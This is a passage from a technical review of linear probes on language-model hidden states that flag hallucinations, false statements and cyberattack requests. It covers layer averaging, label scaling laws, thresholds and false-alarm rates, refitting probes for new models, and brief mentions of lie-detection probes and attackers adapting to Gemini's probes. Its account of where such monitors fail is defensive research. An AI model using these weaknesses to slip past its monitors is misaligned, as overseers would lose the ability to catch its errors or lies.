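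3. During training, average the scores over windows of 16 tokens, and use a softmax to decide how much each window counts toward the loss.
4. In use, smooth the scores with a moving average in which each new token has a weight of 2/17. The highest smoothed value from the 16th token on is the score for the whole text.

The maximum in the last step allows a single suspicious passage to raise the alarm even if the rest of the text is harmless.

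### When averaging helps

Averaging works by cancelling noise. Suppose that *L* layers are equally good at separating wrong outputs from right ones. Each layer's score also contains noise with variance σ², and the noise in any two layers has correlation *r*. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{1}{L^2}\bigl[L\sigma^2 + L(L-1)\,r\sigma^2\bigr] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (L-1)\,r}{L}.$$

If the noise is independent across layers, *r* is 0 and reading four layers cuts the variance to a quarter. But layers of one model share much of their noise, because each hidden state builds on the one before it. With *L* = 4 and *r* = 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.85 of its original value.

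To turn this into an AUROC, let the separation *d* be the gap between the average scores of wrong and right outputs, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A layer with a separation of 1.5 has an AUROC of 0.856. Averaging four such layers raises the separation to $1.5/\sqrt{0.85} = 1.63$ and the AUROC to 0.875.

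More layers would add little, because the variance cannot fall below *r* times its original value however large *L* becomes. In this example, the separation cannot exceed 1.68 and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.882, so four layers already give almost three quarters of the possible gain.

Averaging can also worsen detection if some layers are weak. Averaging a layer that has a separation of 1.5 with a second layer, again with a noise correlation of 0.8, beats the first layer alone only if the second has a separation above about 1.35, or an AUROC above about 0.83. A second layer with a separation of 0.5 would lower the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.77.

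Lee and colleagues saw this effect on hidden states from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over three datasets, LayerMix reached an AUROC of 0.954 with its five selected layers, while averaging all layers gave 0.944. On TruthfulQA, the average of all layers scored 0.916, lower than the 0.924 from the middle layer alone.

In HalluTracer, by contrast, using more layers worked better. Guo and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of true and false statements, 18 combinations in all. In every combination, averaging over all layers gave a higher AUROC than the single layer they selected on the training data. The gain ranged from 0.0055 to 0.0515, and the mean AUROC rose from 0.875 to 0.897. In the nine combinations where they varied the number of layers, AUROC rose as they went from two to four to eight evenly spaced layers, and using all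 layers was at least as good as using eight.

The mean separation rose by 11%, from 1.90 to 2.11. The formula gives that gain for many equally good layers with a noise correlation of about 0.81. The true correlation is probably lower, because most layers are weaker than the selected one, and the noise reduction from averaging must offset that as well as produce the gain.

These gains may be weaker evidence about single-layer probes than they seem, because HalluTracer's "single layer" is the output of one attention head, a small part of what that layer computes. A hidden state also includes the updates from all earlier layers, while a head's output contains only the information that head has gathered. Averaging heads from many layers could therefore recover information that a probe on one full hidden state would already have. When Guo and colleagues applied the same depth average to full hidden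 states, the AUROC changed by at most 0.005 on two of the three statement sets. On the third, HELM, it rose by another 0.018 to 0.023 in five models, so the heads' outputs lacked some useful information there.

### Learned weights against a plain average

An equal average treats a strong layer and a weak one alike, so learned weights should be able to improve on it. For a fixed set of layer scores, the best linear weights have a known formula, Fisher's linear discriminant:

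$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

Here δ is the vector of gaps between wrong and right outputs at each layer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the layers' noise. The formula gives more weight to layers with a large gap and less to layers whose noise is correlated with that of other layers.

Guo and colleagues found almost no benefit from Fisher weights. Mean AUROC over the 18 combinations was 0.896 with Fisher weights and 0.897 with the plain average, and the two never differed by more than 0.0072. The researchers traced the lack of benefit to overlap between layers. Differences between layer scores did separate wrong statements from right ones, but mostly in cases where the average already did so. On the training data, ideal weights would have increased the separation by only 2 to 12%.

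Learned weights also need more data, especially in deep models. The table Σ has 2,080 distinct entries to estimate for the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, against 406 for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. When Guo and colleagues fitted the weights on a sixteenth of the training data, their AUROC was lower than the plain average's in all 18 combinations, by 0.002 to 0.092. A standard correction that pulls the estimated table toward a simpler one removed most of this shortfall. But the corrected weights still had no large advantage over equal ones, even with the correction strength that did best on the test data.

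Attention over layers did worse than averaging in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. They ran CLAP's official code on the same hidden states as their own method, LayerMix. CLAP reached 0.928 and scored below LayerMix in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A probe on the middle layer alone scored 0.941. CLAP was at a slight disadvantage because it was tested with threefold instead of fivefold cross-validation, which left less data for training. Lee and colleagues also note that CLAP was designed for answers that a model writes itself, which their data did not include.

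### What one good layer leaves out

In Llama-3.3-70B, reading four layers gave only a small gain over reading one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared DRIFT, which reads four layers, with single-layer versions on TruthfulQA and on HaluBench, which covers question answering in several subjects.

| Layers read (of 80) | AUROC on TruthfulQA | AUROC on HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.611 | 0.741 |
| 32 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
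| 48 | 0.694 | 0.862 |
| 56 | 0.709 | 0.882 |
| 64 | 0.718 | 0.895 |
| 68 | 0.711 | 0.898 |
| 48, 56, 64 and 68 together | 0.729 | 0.915 |

The four layers together beat the best single layer by 0.011 on TruthfulQA and 0.017 on HaluBench. Moving a single-layer probe from layer 32 to layer 64 gained far more, 0.075 and 0.102. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the four-layer gain as modest but stable over ten random seeds.

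Another single-layer probe, a logistic regression on the last token with the layer chosen by cross-validation, closed that gap. It scored 0.751 on TruthfulQA and 0.911 on HaluBench, while DRIFT, with four layers, scored 0.729 and 0.915. DRIFT averages over all the tokens of the answer instead of using only the last one, so the choice of token seems to matter about as much as three extra layers.

Joining the hidden states worked slightly better than taking differences between them, as DRIFT does. Across 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, the joined probe had a mean AUROC of 0.718 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.706 for the single-layer probe and 0.669 for DRIFT. On HaluBench, the joined probe scored 0.883 and the other two scored 0.879. DRIFT's lower score makes sense because taking differences removes whatever all four layers have in common, which is where Guo and colleagues found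 most of the signal.

All these scores depend on how well the test sets measure errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu warn that four of their six test sets put the right answer in the prompt, so a detector can succeed by comparing texts. On one of the four, HaluEval, a baseline that used only the wording of the right and wrong answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. DRIFT scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. A multi-layer probe's high score on such a set therefore shows little about what the extra layers contribute.

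The two sets in the table also have problems. The wording baseline reached 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on HaluBench. The paper also reports two AUROCs for DRIFT on HaluBench, 0.915 in its main comparison and 0.804 in a test of transfer between datasets. That gap is over six times the gain from reading four layers. On RAGTruth, where human experts checked answers that models had written from source documents, the single-layer probe scored 0.46, no better than chance, and DRIFT's extra layers raised that only to 0.47.

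Lee and colleagues measured an even smaller gain. They used paired examples, in which the model reads a prepared right answer and a prepared wrong one. The best single layer had a mean AUROC of 0.952, and LayerMix had 0.954. They say the practical benefit of LayerMix is that it removes the need to find the best layer on separate data, rather than that it improves accuracy. LayerMix scored 0.013 higher than the middle layer, a common default.

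More complex classifiers on a single layer did not help them either. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations, and none of 12 other designs did better. Wu and Wei found a similar result with far more labels. When they replaced the linear classifier on one layer with small neural networks, the AUROC on *Truth* changed by less than 0.005 on average over 13 base models.

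The paper's title comes from a stronger claim, that nearly all of the signal lies in one direction, δ, which runs from the average hidden state of right answers to that of wrong ones. Scores along δ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, well short of the full probe's 0.952, and removing δ from the hidden states reduced detection to 0.499. That drop is almost automatic, because removing δ gives both groups the same average hidden state, so no linear score can have a different average for each group. Boxo and colleagues instead removed the fitted probe's direction, which leaves the averages different, and they needed many rounds of removal to bring detection down to chance.

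The finding that simple probes suffice applies to paired answers. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues took the direction they had measured on prepared TruthfulQA answers and applied it to answers the model wrote itself. The AUROC was 0.477, about chance. They ruled out answer length as an explanation for their main results, since length alone scored between 0.51 and 0.61, but other differences in wording could still explain them. Two of their three datasets come from the same collections in which Hussain and Kantarcioglu found such differences.

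### One layer and all layers as models grow

Wu and Wei provide the most direct evidence on model size because they tested the last-token probe and CC++ on the same statements from *Truth* in all seven Qwen2.5 sizes.

With few labels, the last-token probe performed best at every model size. Its largest lead was 0.28 AUROC, on the 72B model with 32 labels. CC++ has 655,360 weights on that model, and 32 examples provide almost no information about most of them. CC++ first moved ahead at 10,000 labels on the 14B, 32B and 72B models, and at about 32,000 on the four smaller models.

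With a million labels, CC++'s lead over the last-token probe fell from 0.08 on the 0.5B model to less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. This was only partly because both scores were approaching 1, since the relative reduction in probe error also shrank, from about 30% on the smallest model to at most about 8% on the 72B model.

This pattern extends beyond *Truth* and Qwen2.5. Across six tasks and five model families, the last-token probe's error fell faster with model size than CC++'s in 22 of the 30 task-family combinations. In the three pairs of models with the same number of layers, CC++'s error was also lower in the larger model, typically by about 30%, as the size law predicts from the parameter counts. Its improvement with size is therefore not due only to having more layers to read.

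CC++ could copy almost any single-layer probe by setting the weights of all other layers to zero. When it does worse, the cause must be its training or how it combines tokens, not missing information about the layers. The size laws therefore can't show that single-layer probes will overtake probes that read all layers in larger models, even though the line for the last-token probe is steeper in Qwen2.5.

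The laws are still useful for choosing between the two probes. Wu and Wei used results from Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters to predict that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. They then sampled 200 combinations of model, task and label count. Choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases, compared with 61% for always using CC++ and 68% for switching to CC++ at 10,000 labels.

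Other comparisons across model sizes are less clear. The table shows how HalluTracer's selected layer and its average over all layers performed on three Qwen2.5 models. TrueFalse contains the sentences from Azaria and Mitchell.

| Statements | 7B: one layer, all layers | 14B: one layer, all layers | 32B: one layer, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.800, 0.820 | 0.815, 0.836 | 0.827, 0.840 |
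| TrueFalse | 0.968, 0.974 | 0.978, 0.983 | 0.975, 0.985 |
| HELM | 0.838, 0.879 | 0.845, 0.883 | 0.834, 0.885 |

The average gain from using all layers was 0.022 for the 7B and 14B models and 0.025 for the 32B model, so it did not shrink as the models grew. On HELM, the selected layer did no better at 32B than at 7B, while the average over layers improved slightly. A researcher who read only one attention head per model would conclude that size does not help on these statements. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and a probe on the full hidden state might behave differently.

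Lee and colleagues tested 25 models over a wider range of sizes, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The AUROC on their paired answers rose from 0.86–0.91 for models below 2 billion parameters to nearly 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B. LayerMix matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset, but their scores were close at every model size.

The results for the 12 models in *PARALLAX* show no sign either that probes need to read more layers as models grow. For the three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, the joined probe scored on average 0.02 lower than the single-layer probe on TruthfulQA and 0.01 higher on HaluBench. For the five models with at most 8 billion parameters, it scored on average 0.01 higher on TruthfulQA and about the same on HaluBench.

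### More layers or more tokens

The lead of CC++ on small models could come from the extra tokens it reads instead of the extra layers.

Wu and Wei tested the effect of extra tokens separately, using a single layer of Qwen2.5 and a probe that learned a weight for each of the last 64 token positions. The table shows how much this probe's AUROC exceeded that of the last-token probe. Negative numbers mean the last-token probe did better.

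| Labels | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.028 | −0.057 | −0.065 |
| 10,000 | +0.046 | +0.040 | +0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | not tested | not tested | +0.008 |

Like CC++, reading extra tokens at one layer hurts when labels are scarce, helps when there are more, and helps the larger models less. With a million labels on the 32B model, it gained 0.008, while CC++ gained less than 0.005 by reading more tokens and all 64 layers. With 10,000 labels on the 7B model, the one-layer probe with 64 tokens was already 0.040 ahead of the last-token probe, and CC++ had not yet caught up with it.

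Wu and Wei scored the 64-token probe on a smaller test set, so small differences between the two comparisons mean little. Still, much of CC++'s advantage on *Truth* may come from the tokens. A fair test of the layers would give both probes the same tokens and training method, and vary only the number of layers they read.

### The cost of reading more layers

A single-layer probe on Qwen2.5-72B has 8,192 weights, and CC++ has 80 × 8,192 = 655,360. The model performs about 73 billion multiplications per token, roughly one for each parameter, so scoring a token with CC++ adds less than 0.001% to that computation.

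Moving and storing the hidden states takes more resources. At two bytes per number, one layer produces 16 KB per token and all 80 layers produce 1.3 MB, or 1.3 GB for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A last-token probe on one layer needs only 16 KB for the whole answer. A deployed monitor doesn't have to store all 80 layers' hidden states, because the CC++ score for a token is a sum of one term per layer. The monitor can compute each term as soon as the layer finishes and then discard the hidden state.

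This shortcut is not available during training. Storing the hidden states from all layers for a million 30-token examples would take about 39 TB, compared with 16 GB for the last token at one layer. Rerunning the model on every training pass would avoid this storage, but for a 72-billion-parameter model that takes far more computation than fitting the probe.

Probes that join a few layers take a moderate amount of extra time and memory. Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed their probes on Llama-3.3-70B with the hidden states already loaded. The single-layer probe took 111 milliseconds per prompt and 0.6 GB of memory, the joined probe took 541 milliseconds and 2.5 GB, and DRIFT took 1,191 milliseconds and 4.2 GB. Most of this time must be overhead in the research code, since a computer can do 8,192 multiplications in far less than a millisecond. A better implementation would shorten all three times,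 but the joined probe would still have to read several times as many numbers as the single-layer probe. Its average gain was 0.012 on TruthfulQA and 0.004 on HaluBench.

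## What has to be refitted for each new model

Replacing a model makes the old probe's weights and threshold unreliable, even if the new model's hidden states carry the same error signal. The developer has to refit the weights on labelled examples and choose a new threshold using data that resembles actual use. The relative depth of the best layer carries over better, though mainly within one model family and one task.

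For false facts, refitting the probe took fewer labels on larger models. The threshold is harder to plan for, because the right setting depends on both how often the new model is wrong and how good the probe is.

### Layer, weights, scaling and penalty

Relative depth gives a starting point for the layer search, but the best depth can change with the task. *Grounding Probes* looked for answers that a source text doesn't support and found the best layer at about 60% of depth in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Wu and Wei looked for false facts and found the best layer at 65 to 75% of depth in the same three sizes. The studies also used different tokens, with one averaging the hidden states over the whole answer and the other reading a single token.

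The probe's weights transfer worst, even between models whose hidden states have the same length. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both have hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so a probe trained on the 14B model would run on the 32B model without any warning. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5120} = 0.014$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the two models' error directions are no more related than random ones, the 14B probe's score will have almost nothing to do with the 32B model's errors.

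Standardisation can fail even when the direction is right. The probe's score before squeezing is

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j\,\frac{h_j - m_j}{s_j},$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the average and standard deviation of the *j*-th number in the training data. Suppose an update to the model adds a constant $c_j$ to each number. Every score then moves by the same amount, $\sum_j w_j c_j / s_j$. The AUROC doesn't change, but the probe may now flag everything or nothing. If the update stretches some numbers more than others, the ranking changes as well. Recomputing $m_j$ and $s_j$ takes only unlabelled text and corrects both problems, provided that the numbers still have the same meaning.

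A probe can get worse even when the model isn't replaced. *Grounding Probes* reports that during development a model was accidentally run at a different numerical precision from the one used to fit the probe, and the probe's AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16. A developer who compresses a model to save memory should therefore test the probe again.

The penalty strength also has to be chosen again for each model, because wider hidden states make it easier for a probe to memorise the training data. With the same default penalty for every model, the test AUROC in *Grounding Probes* fell from 0.851 for the 3B model to 0.810 for 7B and 0.801 for 14B, although the 14B probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data. Reducing each hidden state to 512 principal components before fitting the probe reversed the trend, with test scores of 0.879, 0.884 and 0.894. Tuning the penalty worked slightly better.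 A researcher who used one penalty for all sizes would have concluded that probes get worse as models grow.

### A good ranking with too many alarms

A refitted probe can rank outputs well and still raise too many alarms. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) gives an example with OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot attempted five simulated tasks 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of the 100 runs with unaltered images, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

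The probe was a logistic regression fitted to one layer's activations, recorded at every step, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In failed runs with a blocked view, the probe on layer 16 separated the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The warning threshold was the 95th percentile of the probe's scores on runs with unaltered images. On those same runs, the probe started an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run.

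The threshold itself explains much of this. A threshold at the 95th percentile leaves 5% of the steps above it, or 20 in a run of 400, however well the probe ranks them. The probe on layer 10 had an AUROC of only 0.801 and started 4.32 warnings per run, and the much better ranking at layer 16 removed less than a quarter of them.

Some of the warnings may have been correct, because "clean" in this study describes the images, and the robot often failed with clean images too. The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high, because Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the camera image instead of blocking part of it, without refitting the probe, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

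### Alarms when wrong answers become rarer

A threshold can also stop being suitable because the model has improved. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, *T* the share of wrong answers that the probe flags, and *F* its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers, and its probe flags 60% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the probe raises 3,000 true alarms and 950 false ones. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, the same rates produce 600 true alarms and 990 false ones.

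| Wrong answers per 100,000 | False-positive rate | Wrong answers flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 3,000 (60%) | 950 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 600 (60%) | 990 | 38% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | about 300 (30%) | about 95 | 76% |

The last row shows what it would take to get back to 76%, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the probe's AUROC is about 0.97 in all three rows. The developer has to cut the false-positive rate to about a tenth of what it was, and the probe then detects only 30% of the wrong answers. Users still see fewer undetected mistakes than with the old model, about 700 instead of 2,000. The better model therefore needs a stricter threshold, even though the probe ranks its answers equally well.

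*Grounding Probes* reports a similar problem on real answers. It used F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors detected; a perfect detector scores 1. On answers from six models, 35% of the answers contained unsupported claims, and the probe with the largest reader had an F1 of 0.76 at a threshold of 0.5. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, about 10% contained unsupported claims, and F1 was about 0.40. The lower rate of unsupported claims explains only part of the drop, because the probe's ranking was also worse on these answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 compared with 0.89 overall.

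Stricter thresholds take more data to set. Among 1,000 right answers, about ten will score above a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, and chance alone gives the measured rate a margin of about ±0.6 percentage points. At a rate of 0.1%, only about one will, so the developer needs tens of thousands of right answers to set the threshold reliably. There is also less evidence on single-layer probes at 0.1%, since Wu and Wei checked their laws at that rate for CC++ but reported only the 1% rate for the last-token probe.

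A simpler method is to flag the highest-scoring 1% of all answers, right or wrong, which requires no labels. This fixes the number of alarms that people have to check, but the share of flagged answers that are wrong will still fall as the model improves.

### How many labels a new probe needs

Wu and Wei's label laws estimate roughly how many labels are needed to refit the weights. The table shows how many it takes to bring the probe's error on *Truth* half and nine tenths of the way from guessing to the lowest error possible for each model. The halfway numbers come from separate fits to each model's learning curve, and the rest follow from the formulas.

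| Qwen2.5 model | Last-token probe, half | CC++, half | Last-token probe, nine tenths | CC++, nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1,788 | 8,177 | about 66,000 | about 74,000 |
| 7B | 99 | 2,132 | about 3,600 | about 19,000 |
| 32B | 63 | 1,356 | about 2,300 | about 12,000 |
| 72B | 15 | 243 | about 550 | about 2,200 |

A probe that gets only halfway is not yet useful. Its error on the 72B model is about 0.28, compared with about 0.10 for a probe that gets nine tenths of the way. The figure of 15 labels is also an extrapolation, because the smallest training sets had 32. Even so, the last-token probe needs about a hundredth as many labels on the largest model as on the smallest, although it has nine times as many weights to fit.

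The same formulas can be used to choose between the two probes. For the 32B model, the size laws predicted a lowest error of 0.065 for CC++ and 0.077 for the last-token probe. Putting these values into the label laws gave the two learning curves that cross at about 9,000 labels. A developer with fewer labels than that should fit the last-token probe.

However, each model family needs its own constants. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the laws predict that CC++ reaches its halfway point at about 140 labels in Qwen3.5, 440 in Gemma-4 and 1,200 in Qwen2.5. A developer who has never probed a family can't estimate the number of labels needed from model size alone.

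The post-trained models that people use probably need fewer labels than the budget for base models. With the constants fitted on training sets of up to 100,000 labels, the last-token probe needs about 3,000 labels to get nine tenths of the way on the 7B base model, but only about 370 on the post-trained version.

More labels also can't make up for a model that is too small. Reaching an error of 0.10 on *Truth* with CC++ took 17,000 labels on the 14B model, 9,900 on the 32B and 2,900 on the 72B. None of the four smaller models reached 0.10 with a million labels, and no model reached 0.05.

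The work needed to label examples depends on the kind of error. A developer can reuse the labels in *Truth* for every new model and only has to run the texts through that model, but a probe for a model's own mistakes needs new labels each time. The label laws also assume equal numbers of right and wrong examples. To collect 500 wrong answers, a developer has to check about 10,000 answers from a model that is wrong 5% of the time, but about 50,000 from one that is wrong 1% of the time. The probe may need fewer labels on a better model, but collecting them can take more work. The extra checking matters less for tool calls or mathematics, where software can check the answers, than for tasks that need human judges.

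### Probes on deployed models

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one layer in the middle of the model, but most read every token and some include small neural networks. Because the probes target harmful input, the study is evidence about running probes in practice but not about detecting errors in the model's output.

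The main problem was that probes trained on short inputs did not generalise well to long ones, and training on long inputs directly raised the training cost more than tenfold. One reason for the poor generalisation is that averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes a short signal in a long input. If 50 tokens reveal an attack and score 10 each, while all other tokens score 0, the average is 1 in an input of 500 tokens and 0.01 in one of 50,000.

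Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use only the highest-scoring tokens or passages instead of averaging over the whole input. These did better on long inputs, but longer inputs also have more tokens that could exceed the threshold by chance. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding it, the probe would raise a false alarm on about 1% of inputs with 1,000 tokens and 63% of inputs with 100,000. Real tokens are not independent, so the increase would be smaller, but a threshold that suits short inputs may still be too low for long ones.

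The researchers chose each threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the largest weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. The validation data contained only short inputs, so the tests on long inputs, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks measure both how well the probe ranks inputs and how well the threshold works on new kinds of data.

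A cascade with two thresholds combines the probe with a language model. Inputs that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one trigger the safeguard, and the language model judges the rest. In one setup, the language model judged only 8% of inputs, and the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Both thresholds depend on the distribution of probe scores, so a new model can change how many inputs reach the more expensive judge.

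According to Kramár and colleagues, these results informed Google's deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini. They add that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The paper therefore shows that a developer found single-layer probes useful enough to deploy, but it doesn't give the model's parameter count, so the result can't be related to model size.

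The FAR.AI study of lie detection included a model with more than 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 405B. The study's probes raised more false alarms when they were trained on a different set of lies from the one they were tested on, so even a probe that does well on familiar data needs its threshold checked on the data it will be used on.

### Mapping a probe to another model

Some refitting might be avoidable if the new model's hidden states are a simple transformation of the old model's. Leask and Al Moubayed developed a way to write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's hidden states while keeping the probe's performance.

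A simplified case shows why this could help. Let $h_1, \dots, h_{10}$ be the hidden states for ten example texts, and let the direction be $w = \sum_i a_i h_i$, with weights $a_i$ that add up to zero. Suppose the new model rotates every hidden state by *R* and shifts it by *c*, so that $h' = Rh + c$. Running the same ten texts through the new model and keeping the weights $a_i$ gives

$$w' = \sum_i a_i h'_i = Rw, \qquad w' \cdot h' = w \cdot h + (Rw)\cdot c.$$

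The last term is the same for every text, so the new probe ranks all outputs exactly as the old one did. This ranking requires no new labels, and only the threshold has to change.

A simple transformation may not fully describe how two real models differ. Leask and Al Moubayed compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that simple transformations explain part of the poor transfer between them in some cases. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and normally has hidden states of the same length. Two separately trained models, or two sizes from one family, have much less in common, so this result doesn't show that a probe trained on one would work on the other.

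Another possibility is to train the new probe to reproduce the old probe's scores on texts given to both models. This also requires no new labels, but the new probe would copy the old one's mistakes. If the old model never learned a fact, its probe can't supply a good score for it, even though the new model may have learned it, so much of the benefit of a larger model could be lost.

### Using one fixed model as the reader

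A developer can also keep the probe on one fixed model and run all the other models' outputs through that model. The probe's weights, layer and standardisation then stay the same, and the developer can monitor even models whose hidden states are inaccessible. Wu and Wei's false-fact probes already work this way, since none of the models they probed wrote the statements.

*Grounding Probes* tested the approach on answers that six models wrote from source documents. The reader model receives the documents, the question and the answer, but generates no text. The probe averages the hidden states of one middle layer over the answer's tokens, then applies a logistic regression fitted on 15,090 human-labeled answers. The table shows the results on 2,700 other answers.

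| Reader model | AUROC | Reading time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 119 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 120 ms |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 198 ms |

To test the probe on an unfamiliar model, the researchers removed one of the six models from the training data and refitted the probe. In their analysis, this could have lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. That is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on one model's writing style, though all six models date from 2023 and newer ones may make different mistakes.

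These scores contrast with the AUROC of 0.46 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu got from a last-token probe on the same collection of answers, RAGTruth. The choice of token may matter, though their experiment also differed in the model and other parts of the setup. In *Grounding Probes*, averaging over the answer gave scores 0.10 to 0.12 higher than reading its second-to-last token.

A small reader probably does well here because it can check whether the documents support a claim without having learned the facts itself. Tan and colleagues' two-model probe had no documents, and small second models added almost nothing to it. A fixed reader for factual mistakes would therefore need to be large, and a developer may have to replace it when the monitored models have more factual knowledge than it does.

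Wu and Wei's laws can help choose the reader's size. In one example, CC++ would need about 14,900 labels to reach an error of 0.13 on *Truth* with a 7B model, and about 7,230 with a 14B model. Wu and Wei estimated training compute as parameters times labels, which came out slightly lower for the larger model. In 45 such comparisons, choosing by the laws gave the option that needed less compute 33 times, while a rule of switching to the larger model once the learning curve flattened was right 26 times. The estimate leaves out the compute needed to run the reader on every answer for as long as the service operates, so in practice the larger model would usually need more compute overall.

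*External Observers May See More Clearly* tested whether a smaller model reading a text can match a probe on the model that wrote it. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, read answers by Mistral-7B, and the task was to find the first token of each unsupported passage. Performance was measured by area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores 0.005. With a classifier that labels the whole sequence of tokens together, SmolLM2 scored 0.242 and Mistral's own activations scored 0.221. With a simpler network that scores each token separately, Mistral's activations scored higher, at 0.172 to SmolLM2's 0.130.

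This is weak evidence for fixed readers. The test data contained only 57 such first tokens, and the researchers trained each classifier once. All of their classifiers read several layers and were more complex than a linear probe. The simplest one performed better on the model's own activations.

Even if the reader stays the same, it needs a new threshold when the monitored model changes, because a better model makes fewer mistakes. If the reader is replaced, the probe needs a new layer and new weights. In *Grounding Probes*, reading adds 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer, and applying the probe takes less than half a millisecond.

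The reader also can't use information that exists only inside the monitored model, so it would give the same score to the two identically worded denials in *Telling FIBS*, even though only one was a lie.
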